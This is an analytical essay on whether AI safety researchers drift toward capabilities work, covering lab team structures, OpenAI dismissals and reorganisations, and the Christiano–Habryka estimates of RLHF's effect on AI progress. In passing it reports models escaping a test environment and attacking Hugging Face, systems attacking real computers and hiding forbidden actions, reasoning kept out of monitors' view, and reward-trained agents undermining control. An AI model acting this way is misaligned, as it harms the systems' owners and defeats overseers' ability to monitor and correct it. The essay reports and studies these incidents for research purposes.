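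A better study would record each safety researcher's degree subject, previous jobs and reasons for entering the field. It would then collect a description of what they did at work every year for at least five years. Outside raters would classify these descriptions without seeing the person's background or team name. Someone who spent the year improving a model's general reasoning would count as a capabilities researcher even on a team called "alignment", so the study would catch moves within a lab. It would also need to follow people who started in capabilities in the same year as the safety researchers started.

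The 2024 survey recorded both degrees and jobs, but MATS didn't report how the two were related. Clay lists as still open the related question of how people's academic backgrounds correlate with their paths through several fellowships. Comparing people by training would require a large sample. If 20% of capabilities-trained researchers moved into capabilities jobs within five years, compared with 10% of the others, a study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, it would need about 430 in each group, nearly as many as all the fellows MATS had trained by the start of 2026. Several programmes would have to pool their records.

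Even a clear difference between the groups might come from the job market rather than from training. Capabilities teams make more offers to engineers than to philosophers, so more engineers would leave even if both groups cared equally about safety. Researchers could ask participants which offers they had turned down, much as Stern did with biologists, and compare people who had similar choices. Physicists and mathematicians would be the most useful comparison group, because the labs recruit them for capabilities work too.

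## How labs organise safety work and what staff say about it

A safety researcher's work can also change because her employer reorganises her team. OpenAI has closed or broken up several safety teams since 2024. When a company closes a team, its members may be given the same duties elsewhere in the company, be assigned to work on the next model, or leave for a competitor's safety team. Only reassignment to the next model is career drift, though critics often treat each closure as a move from safety to capabilities.

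### Three ways to organise safety staff

AI companies mostly organise safety work through some mix of three arrangements, which differ in who chooses the problems and who controls the supply of computing power.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the problems | Where computing power comes from | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate long-term team | The team's own leaders | A budget that company leaders promise and can withhold | Progress on a problem that future models will pose |
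| Safety staff in training or product teams | Whoever is responsible for the next model | The budget for training that model | A model that behaves better and is still useful |
| A release-testing team | A list of dangers in company policy, and the release schedule | Enough to test each new model, often quickly | Finding a danger before customers do |

A separate safety team has the most freedom to study problems that no current product has, but it has to compete for computing power with teams that bring in revenue. Safety staff who help train the next model rarely have to compete for it, because the company is paying for the training run anyway. But they have less reason to work on anything that won't affect that model, so topic drift seems most likely among them. The difficulty for release testers is that they have to get the best possible performance out of a model to learn the most it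 can do, and capabilities researchers also want that skill.

Team names are a poor guide to how labs divide safety work from product work. Anthropic says on its *Alignment* page that its alignment team studies the risks of AI models, builds methods and datasets for training Claude, and develops Claude's "ideal persona", a mix of long-term research and product work. Its *Societal Impacts* page describes researchers who study how Claude affects people's thinking, work and relationships, then use the findings to improve models and products. According to its *Frontier Red Team* page, the company's testers look for the full extent of models' abilities and build trial defences against the risks they find. Their listed projects include using language models to verify software, which helps defend against those risks and also promotes the models.

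### The Superalignment team

OpenAI tried having a separate team for long-term safety work on a large scale. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that aimed to work out within four years how to align AI much smarter than people. In the team's best-known experiment, researchers trained a strong model on the answers of a much weaker one to simulate people supervising AI that knows more than they do.

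OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later, the promised 20 units would be 2% of the total, and less if the team had to spread them over the four years.

Leike resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then interviewed about half a dozen people and reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

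Leike joined Anthropic to lead a team working on much the same problems, and some of his colleagues followed him. John Schulman took over alignment work at OpenAI until he left that August. Sutskever is a mixed case because he founded Safe Superintelligence, which says it will advance safety and capabilities together. Most of these moves look like safety researchers changing employers. Before the team closed, it had trouble getting computing power, which may have pushed its researchers towards projects more useful to the product. This is better evidence of drift, but neither Leike nor Fortune names a project that the team changed for this reason.

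### Mission alignment and preparedness

In September 2024, OpenAI formed a misleadingly named "mission alignment" team, led by Joshua Achiam, to explain and promote its stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The team had six or seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. Achiam became "chief futurist", and OpenAI said the others had moved to similar work elsewhere in the company. The closure may have removed some people whose job was to remind colleagues of the mission, but it is very weak evidence about technical research.

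The preparedness team mattered more to model releases. OpenAI set it up in late 2023 to test whether new models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a machine-learning professor on leave from MIT. In July 2024 OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning but said he would still contribute to safety. This is one of the clearest known moves from a safety job to a capabilities job inside a lab. The team was still open at the time, so a count of team closures would miss the move.

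Two years later, in July 2026, OpenAI changed the management above the testers. Chen, in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, relayed reports that one executive would run both research and safety. This might help safety staff, because the executive who hears their requests for computing power could also grant them. It might also leave them without a senior person whose only job is to argue for safety when safety work would delay a model.

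In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after some of the company's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, wrote that this left each kind of risk with its own owner and no single team looking at all of them. OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team, and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

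Both sides say that senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks separately, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. They disagree about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. For drift, it matters more whether the biological specialist can still delay a release, and whether her manager judges her by the dangers she finds or by how quickly the model ships. Neither account makes this clear. A specialist who works among the people training a model may catch a problem earlier than an outside tester would, but she may also find it harder to tell them to stop.

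### The dismissals of October 2026

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they published a letter they had sent to the company's safety oversight groups. OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The company denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not say what information was involved.

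Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' behaviour open to monitoring. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported.

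Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about information while doing honest safety work, especially if the rule is broad and the work involves outsiders. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team for an alleged leak. He said he had only sent outside researchers a safety document, with the sensitive parts removed, for comment. Without the company's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the punishment was proportionate in either case.

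The October dismissals could cause topic drift among the people who remain. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the case had already discouraged staff from disagreeing openly. Cautious colleagues might now avoid projects that require sharing results with METR or a competitor, and choose work they can finish inside the company. That would reduce outside oversight even if their new projects had nothing to do with capabilities.

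### A change of topic at Anthropic

Researchers can change topics without moving closer to capabilities research. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It looks for signs of misalignment that a model does not put into words, and traces the causes of bad behaviour. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

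Lindsey's reasons come from changes in the models. People have monitored AI systems partly by reading their written reasoning, but newer systems can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Claude and other systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Reading its internal activity is one of the few ways to find out.

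The team therefore changed topics in response to new risks, so the change is weak evidence of drift. The new projects also look no closer to capabilities research than the old ones. A monitor that detects deception has fewer obvious capability uses than the discovery of induction heads had. Tracing the causes of bad behaviour is more worrying, because the method an engineer uses to find out why a model hides a forbidden action may also show why it gives up on a coding task.

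Commercial interests may still have influenced the change. Anthropic has to explain its models' misconduct to customers and governments, so it benefits from research that produces explanations quickly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how the team gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems it thought mattered for safe AI, and to measure its progress by experiment. The two rival companies may have changed their approach because both saw the same dangers, or because fast feedback appeals to researchers and managers everywhere. If commercial pressure was the main cause, it led to more practical safety research at both companies.

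### What researchers said in interviews

Researchers' own opinions can also push them towards empirical work. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about the field's strategy and mistakes. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments about AI risk. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic defended the older theoretical research, saying there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on, but he thought the best work was now all empirical. Someone with that view would move towards experiments on language models even if their employer did not care what they studied.

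Several of the experts were unhappy about the field's ties to AI companies. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist, because the companies, all founded partly out of concern about safety, may now be hastening the arrival of powerful AI. Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, since the release of ChatGPT made governments pay attention. Three others said safety researchers were too close to the companies. Researchers who work there may want their employer to win the race, and their contracts limit what they can say about the company, in some cases for life. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR AI, wanted more voices from universities and other institutions without a corporate interest.

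Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that people in AI safety had persuaded themselves that the best way to save the world was the technical work they already enjoyed. Her criticism is similar to the explanation that researchers' skills and tastes cause topic drift, and it applies whether or not a lab employs them.

Five out of 17 is not an estimate of opinion in the field, because McLean chose people partly for their seniority, their diversity and how easy they were to reach, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The interviewer also did not raise every topic with everyone, so the other 12 did not necessarily approve of the companies. The questions did not cover how people's own research had changed. The interviews do show that some respected safety researchers, including a few who work closely with the labs, share some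 of the critics' worries.

### Whether to take a safety job at a lab

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, moved from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He set out the case for and against the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). In its favour, he argues that his background suits the task and that he would learn how frontier AI development works after years of writing about it from a distance.

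He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. It contributes to the AI race, but as a frontier company it can also study dangerous behaviour in the strongest models, publish what it finds, and support regulation with unusual credibility. But he bases the decision on the effect of his own work there rather than on Anthropic's overall effect, because he thinks a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall.

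Carlsmith is about to start a job at Anthropic despite severe doubts. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He would support the right kind of global ban on building it until people understand much more. He also accepts that Anthropic's researchers have sped up capabilities in the past, citing Dario Amodei's work on early GPT models. But he thinks parts of the safety community have been too wary of safety work that might speed up capabilities.

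He takes the danger to his own judgement seriously, and plans to keep talking to people outside the company and to live cheaply enough that he could afford to leave. But he decided to accept Anthropic shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for himself and his family. In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that somebody who helps judge whether Claude is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected their decisions, and that friendships at work and a secure, high-status job were stronger sources of bias. Another reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee's reply is more worrying than reassuring, because paying safety staff entirely in cash would not remove the bias that comes from friendships at work.

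People who advise engineers against joining labs argue that the labs favour safety research that makes the next model easier to sell or its risks easier to excuse, and neglect the hardest alignment problems. Most of these critics don't predict that a lab will order its safety staff to work on capabilities. But if they are right about which research labs favour, a researcher could keep a safety job for her whole career and still help the company build stronger AI. Their argument fits the companies' publications, which cluster around methods that are ready to use, and the Superalignment team's trouble getting computing power. However, the critics rarely separate the claim that labs favour useful research from the claim that this research speeds up AI substantially, and the first could be true without the second.

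Spillover doesn't depend entirely on where a researcher works. Outsiders used Anthropic's published findings about induction heads, and a non-profit's findings would have been just as easy to use. The distinctive risk of a lab job is that the company can apply an unpublished result to its own models while the researcher's contract stops her from taking it elsewhere. Critics reasonably see this as the worst outcome, since the result would help capabilities researchers inside the company but not safety researchers outside it.

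Some people join labs hoping to warn the public if something goes badly wrong. Critics reply that companies will share their most alarming information with only a few senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets one chance, and that evidence that frightens experts may not persuade politicians. They are also sceptical of joining a lab to learn on the job, because an engineer good enough for a frontier lab could already do useful research at a non-profit such as METR or Redwood. This last point applies especially to capabilities-trained engineers, whose skills both kinds of employer want.

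*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, an online essay, adds that Anthropic has moved from internal research and cautious demonstrations towards selling models to Amazon and the military since its supporters first urged engineers to apply. 80,000 Hours kept recommending jobs there despite the change, according to the essay. Advice to join a company can therefore go out of date while the people who followed it still work there.

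### How much influence employees have

Events in 2026 suggest that employees can sometimes change a lab's course, although critics also say they can't. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers, and it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. More than 1,000 people at AI companies signed a petition for slower development.

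It is hard to know how much of this the employees caused. OpenAI said its positions depended mainly on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources said executives were responding to a political backlash and expected some regulation anyway. The changes also concerned lobbying and lawmaking more than the pace of research.

Curi attributes the researchers' influence to the shortage of people who can push models forward, the best of whom have had pay offers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A company will try very hard to keep someone it needs for its next model. A safety researcher it needs less has less bargaining power, as the October dismissals may show. This gives safety-minded engineers a reason to become valuable at capabilities work, in the hope of using their influence later. Their careers can then drift toward capabilities through a series of steps that each look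 like good strategy.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who resign over safety get a lot of attention. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported that several researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a week that February. One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led research on safeguards at Anthropic and said he hoped to study poetry. Jacob Coxon, who left pretraining at Anthropic in September, reached far more people. We can learn from these departures why unhappy people leave, but contented colleagues have no comparable reason to write publicly about their work.

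Employment also limits what people can say. In 2024 OpenAI stopped enforcing agreements that barred departing staff from ever criticising it, after journalists revealed that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Anthropic has also dropped secret agreements of this kind, which Carlsmith says were wrong. Under terms he negotiated before joining, Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write about anything else if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He expects informal pressure to remain, and says losing the freedom to write would be a strong reason to leave. Few new employees could negotiate the same terms, and most don't already have an audience for their writing.

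Staff testimony is most useful for specific facts the speaker was in a position to know, such as whether a team got its computing power. It is a poor way to estimate how many people drift towards capabilities research, because current staff have reasons to sound content, people who resigned have reasons to sound critical, and someone whose projects changed a little each year may never have noticed. Carlsmith published his views in detail before he started the job, so he and his readers can check later whether his views have moved towards his employer's.

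## Estimates of how much safety research speeds up AI progress

A few people, mostly in online discussions, have tried to estimate how many days or weeks sooner powerful AI will arrive because of safety researchers. Even a complete record of these researchers' jobs, projects and spillovers would not show this. The estimates are guesses, but the arithmetic behind them shows which assumptions matter.

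### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

The best-known exchange took place in the comments on Paul Christiano's 2023 retrospective, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that ChatGPT led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and attributed at least half of that to RLHF.

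Christiano thought $10 billion was far too high and asked how much investment there was in total. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, including internal spending by large technology companies. He thought the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. On these estimates, product success could change yearly investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, and the $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT is 8% to 20% of that.

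Christiano instead compared the $10 billion with the whole total, which gives an increase of 2% (10/500) to 5% (10/200), and he was willing to accept a figure of that size. He guessed that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) forward by one or two weeks, and a one-year rise by less than a week. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

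Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and so should count for three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate would have to come from his other reasons, such as a small chance that ChatGPT had dramatically changed the race between companies.

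All these percentages depend on a total that neither of them had measured. Another participant thought Habryka's total was much too high and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies combined. Ten billion dollars would be 20% of that, but anyone who lowered the total that much would probably lower the figure for ChatGPT too.

Christiano first objected that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion of investment, then so did many other things, and their effects would add up to far more than investment ever varied. He later corrected himself, because the squares of independent effects add up, not the effects themselves. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each would produce a typical variation of √(100 × 10²), or $100 billion, rather than $1 trillion. One product could therefore have a $10 billion effect even if many other causes had effects as large.

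Christiano gave a much smaller figure for his own work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He "would wildly guess" that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. His estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT is compatible with this because many other people built ChatGPT and OpenAI chose to release it.

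### What they disagreed about

Habryka and Christiano disagreed more about how much RLHF brought AGI forward than about how much ChatGPT did. If RLHF accounts for at least half of the 8 to 16 weeks Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, it brought AGI forward by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only by imitation would have done about as well, which implies that RLHF accounts for very little of his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks.

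Christiano's evidence came from two models that OpenAI released in 2022. text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate answers that people rated highly, while text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF and was only modestly better in the comparisons he had seen. Others pointed out that OpenAI might also have made other changes between the two models, including to the pretraining text. One user found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation than text-davinci-002, while another thought it was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

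The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened and insulted some users. Habryka relied on another commenter's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and argued that the next-best method had produced something no company could sell. Another participant replied that Microsoft had done the training badly. Text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA had not gone through RLHF either, but they did not repeat themselves a lot as Sydney did. Sydney could also search the web, where some users had planted text for it to find. Habryka accepted that poor data might be to blame, but offered to bet that more supervised training alone would still leave Sydney with much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

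One commenter suggested that RLHF does little to improve a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones. If so, both men could be partly right, because people comparing typical answers would see a modest difference, while a company deciding whether to release a chatbot would see a large one. This is plausible and fits the caution of large companies, but Sydney is weak evidence for it as long as the account of its training is a guess.

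They also disagreed about replaceability. Christiano thought the public would soon have noticed how good language models were anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT mostly brought investment forward by a few months, so the useful calculation is how much money was invested earlier than it would have been, and how much earlier. Habryka gave more weight to chance and individual decisions. Christiano said this was a persistent disagreement between them that extended to other technologies.

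Christiano has also argued that critics should blame the release of ChatGPT rather than the research on RLHF. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant well before ChatGPT and used it for research without publicizing it, although it believed a public demonstration would help it raise money. This is a good reason to separate RLHF's effect from ChatGPT's. It does less to ease concerns about spillover, because researchers who invent a method rarely control who releases a product based on it.

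Estimates in weeks leave out effects on competition, regulation and public opinion. Habryka worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks of speedup. He expected regulation to become harder once Google and Microsoft had both committed to the race, and he considered them less careful than the leading AI labs of the time. Another participant thought regulation might become easier, because large companies often support rules that burden smaller competitors and sudden disruption could make the public more willing to restrict AI.

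Safety research could affect competition even if capabilities researchers never used it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, an online essay about the probability of an AI catastrophe, argues that without regulation only cautious companies will adopt costly new safety checks, which will slow them down and let reckless companies take the lead. The essay has no data, and it concedes that customers and investors might prefer safer companies. But if its argument is right, choosing research with no commercial use is not a reliable way to avoid making the race worse. RLHF spread because it helped the companies that used it, but a method that only slows its users may be adopted by too few companies, or only by the cautious ones.

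### The workforce argument

Christiano also estimates that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety, and none of them cared whether their results helped capabilities, they would speed up AI progress by less than 1%. He thinks adding 10% more capabilities researchers would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers crowd one another and progress also depends on computing power. He expects safety researchers to add less because they aren't trying to make AI more capable.

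The crowding comes partly from the shortage of easy improvements. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano said that language-model research had kept up its pace largely because the field doubled in size each time the problems became twice as hard.

A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that the speed of progress grows as the square root of the labour that goes into capabilities:

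speed = (C + p × S)^0.5

Suppose 90% of researchers work on capabilities (C = 0.9), 10% work on safety (S = 0.1), and a safety researcher adds one-tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does (p = 0.1). The effective labour is then C + pS = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91, compared with 0.9 without the safety researchers. The ratio is 1.011, and its square root is about 1.0055, so the safety researchers speed up progress by about 0.55%, or about 8 days over four years.

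The table shows how the result changes with p. The last column uses an exponent of 0.31 instead of 0.5, which matches Christiano's guess that 10% more capabilities researchers would add 3%.

| Safety researcher's productivity for capabilities (p) | Gain with exponent 0.5 | Days in four years | Gain with exponent 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55% | 8 | 0.34% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5.4% | 79 | 3.3% |
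| 2 | 11% | 154 | 6.4% |

The result depends mainly on p, the assumed productivity. Using the smaller exponent reduces the gain by about 40%, but raising p from 0.1 to 2 makes it almost 20 times larger. The gain stays within Christiano's limit of 1% if p is below about 0.18 with the larger exponent, or 0.29 with the smaller one. Nobody has measured p. Most safety researchers aren't trying to improve capabilities, which suggests a low value, but some of the people who led the work on GPT-3 came from a safety team.

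The model also assumes that safety researchers would otherwise have left AI. That may be right for a philosopher, but a capabilities-trained engineer would probably have taken a capabilities job. If everyone in the safety group moved to capabilities and became fully productive there, effective labour would rise from 0.91 to 1 and progress would be about 4.8% faster. On these assumptions, an engineer who leaves a capabilities team for a safety team slows AI progress, despite some spillover, as long as p is below 1 and her old employer doesn't replace her.

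People who agree on the size of the speed-up can still disagree about whether the research was worth doing. Christiano suggests valuing a project by its safety progress minus X times its acceleration of AI, where X is how bad it is to lose time. He would prefer ten units of safety progress with one unit of capabilities progress to one unit of safety progress alone. Someone with a high enough X would prefer the single unit of safety progress.

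### Rare, large spillovers

A few very large effects can account for most of an average. Suppose that 99 of every 100 safety researchers each contribute one-tenth as much to capabilities as a capabilities researcher does, while the hundredth makes a discovery that contributes as much as 190 capabilities researchers. The average is (99 × 0.1 + 190) / 100, or about 2, which is the bottom row of the table. Someone who interviewed ten safety researchers at random would probably miss the rare researcher who made such a discovery and conclude that spillover was negligible.

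GPT-3 is the obvious candidate for a case of safety research speeding up AI progress. Christiano thinks safety-minded people sped up AI almost entirely by correcting one persistent mistake, researchers' preference for clever ideas over spending money on larger models. But he doesn't count this as a by-product of safety research, because the people who trained GPT-3 meant to advance capabilities.

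Some critics would also count the founding of AI companies. They argue that people worried about AI safety helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the two companies account for a large share of the past decade's progress. Christiano's exclusion makes sense when estimating the effects of safety research, but an estimate of what happens when people enter AI because they are worried about it would miss most of the possible harm if it left out GPT-3 and the two companies.

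A newcomer may have less effect now. One defender of safety research argued that its early advocates sped up AI because so few machine-learning researchers then took AGI seriously, whereas many do now. A critic replied that people who think independently about advanced AI still supply the ideas that others follow. If the critic is right, p may still be high for a few unusual researchers even though it has fallen for most.

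### Whether everyone can use the same excuse

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an online essay responding to Christiano, objects to the defence that others would soon have done the same work. It argues that if every alignment researcher reasoned this way, their small contributions would quickly add up.

The objection is strong against the replaceability argument. Suppose ten teams could each invent a method within a year. One team holding back would make almost no difference, but if all ten held back, the method might arrive several years later. Someone choosing a job can reasonably consider what the other teams will do, but a funder who supports all ten, or a community deciding on a rule, has to consider their combined effect. The objection largely doesn't apply to the workforce argument, because that argument estimates the effect of all safety researchers together.

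The essay also argues that small gains matter more when they come early, because progress compounds. It illustrates this with a graph in which a slightly raised exponential curve reaches a lethal level of capability much sooner. A commenter objected that the "slight" increase on the graph equaled the progress everyone else would make in at least a third of the remaining time.

Exponential growth alone doesn't make early gains more important than later ones. If capabilities double every year, the field takes about five days to improve them by 1%. A discovery that adds 1% therefore brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whether it comes ten years or one year before AI becomes dangerous. The gap between capabilities with and without the discovery widens over time, but the time saved stays the same.

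Early gains matter more if growth is faster than exponential, as another commenter suggested. If the growth rate rises in proportion to capabilities, a 1% improvement shortens the time left before capabilities shoot upwards by about 1%. That is about 36 days if ten years remain, but less than four days if one year remains. The essay gives no reason to think AI progress followed such a curve in 2020, though AI systems that improve their successors could produce one.

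### Overhangs and hidden warning signs

Even a correct estimate of how much a method sped up AI might overstate the harm. Christiano argues that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, which can consist of unused abilities as well as unused chips. He thinks people would have underestimated AI for longer, then rushed to catch up when they realised their mistake. He would rather a transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who already spend a lot have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

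Christiano also expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so time near the end is worth more to them than time now. Suppose that holding back a method delays AI by ten weeks at first, but faster progress later makes up seven of them. AI arrives three weeks later overall, but safety researchers have gained ten early weeks and lost seven late ones. They benefit only if a late week is worth less than about 1.4 early weeks. Christiano concludes that these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF, though he doesn't give figures.

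*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replies that closing an overhang itself advances capabilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step. According to the essay, hardly anyone outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years. Once it became widely known, companies trained their models to use it, and the models improved significantly.

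One commenter on the essay argued that closing an overhang early would clearly help only if somebody would almost certainly close it anyway, and if closing it early didn't attract more money or lead to new discoveries. ChatGPT fails the second condition, since even Christiano accepts that it increased investment. He could reply that early investment leaves less room for a later surge, but that is true only if there is a limit to what investors will eventually spend. The overhang argument therefore gives better support for the claim that weeks of delay differ in value than for the claim that ChatGPT's effect was harmless.

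Safety methods might also speed up AI progress by hiding warning signs. A chatbot that misbehaves in public can slow progress because it embarrasses its developer and alarms governments. If RLHF removes the visible failures but leaves more dangerous ones, it may give people a false sense of security. Investment figures would not capture this effect.

Christiano doubts that visible failures would have led to better solutions. He thinks developers who ran into a problem that RLHF could fix would use RLHF then, or find a cruder fix. Microsoft first responded to Sydney's outbursts by limiting the length of conversations, which gives his view some support. But the public can still remember and learn from a failure that was crudely fixed, so his argument is more convincing about how engineers would respond than about what governments would learn.

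His more recent warnings make hidden failures look more serious. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide that they did so. He adds that recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. His warning is about reinforcement learning in general, so it isn't evidence that RLHF in particular hid anything.

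In a November podcast interview, Paul Christiano argued that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, 2026). According to the interview's summary, he thinks better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Neither that summary nor his September statement revises his 2023 estimates of how much RLHF sped up AI.

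### What automated research changes

The workforce argument is based on the number of people doing research, but AI systems now do a growing share of that research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that AI systems may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure.

To predict which kinds of research AI will speed up first, one forecaster rated five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, including the quality of feedback, the need for new ideas and the dependence on computing power. On a ten-point scale of how readily AI could speed up the work, the capabilities areas averaged 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21. Software that lets a model act as an agent scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest, at 4.04. The forecaster expects most areas of capabilities research to become ten times faster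 before most areas of safety research do.

The ratings combine the forecaster's judgement with that of three chatbots, and the averages depend on how much weight each factor gets. A commenter argued that capabilities researchers will need longer and longer tasks to tell whether a new model is better, while many safety experiments can stay short. Another pointed out that safety researchers can sometimes use large amounts of mediocre work, such as thousands of simple sabotage attempts to test a monitor.

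Experiments already show that AI can do some safety research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI systems devised training methods and data to reduce ten alignment problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and largely preserved the models' general capability. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the result is consistent with the forecast that AI will be slower to help with safety problems that nobody can measure.

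The hardest of these may be deciding whether the next model is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next, taking on more of the work each time. At every step, researchers have to estimate the probability that the new model is not scheming. The first generation has to be trustworthy, and each new model must be only slightly more capable than the last. Such a programme depends on capabilities research to supply its AI agents, and it fails if that research moves too fast.

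Automation also changes what the productivity figure p means. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a lab that, at full speed, gives half its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research. Safety therefore gets about 9% of the research computing power, close to the 10% of staff in the workforce model. But an AI system that can design training methods to reduce deception can probably also design methods to improve coding, and a company could move it from one task to the other without hiring or retraining anybody. If safety researchers build AI systems that are better at research, p for that work could be near 1, or higher if capabilities teams have ten times as much computing power to run them.

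For a sense of scale, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled how much time various slowdowns would gain. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) considers Anthropic's plan to delay a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues. The model's median estimate is a delay of only two or three days in dangerous capabilities, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. If a company waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, full automation of that research would arrive about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest partly because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

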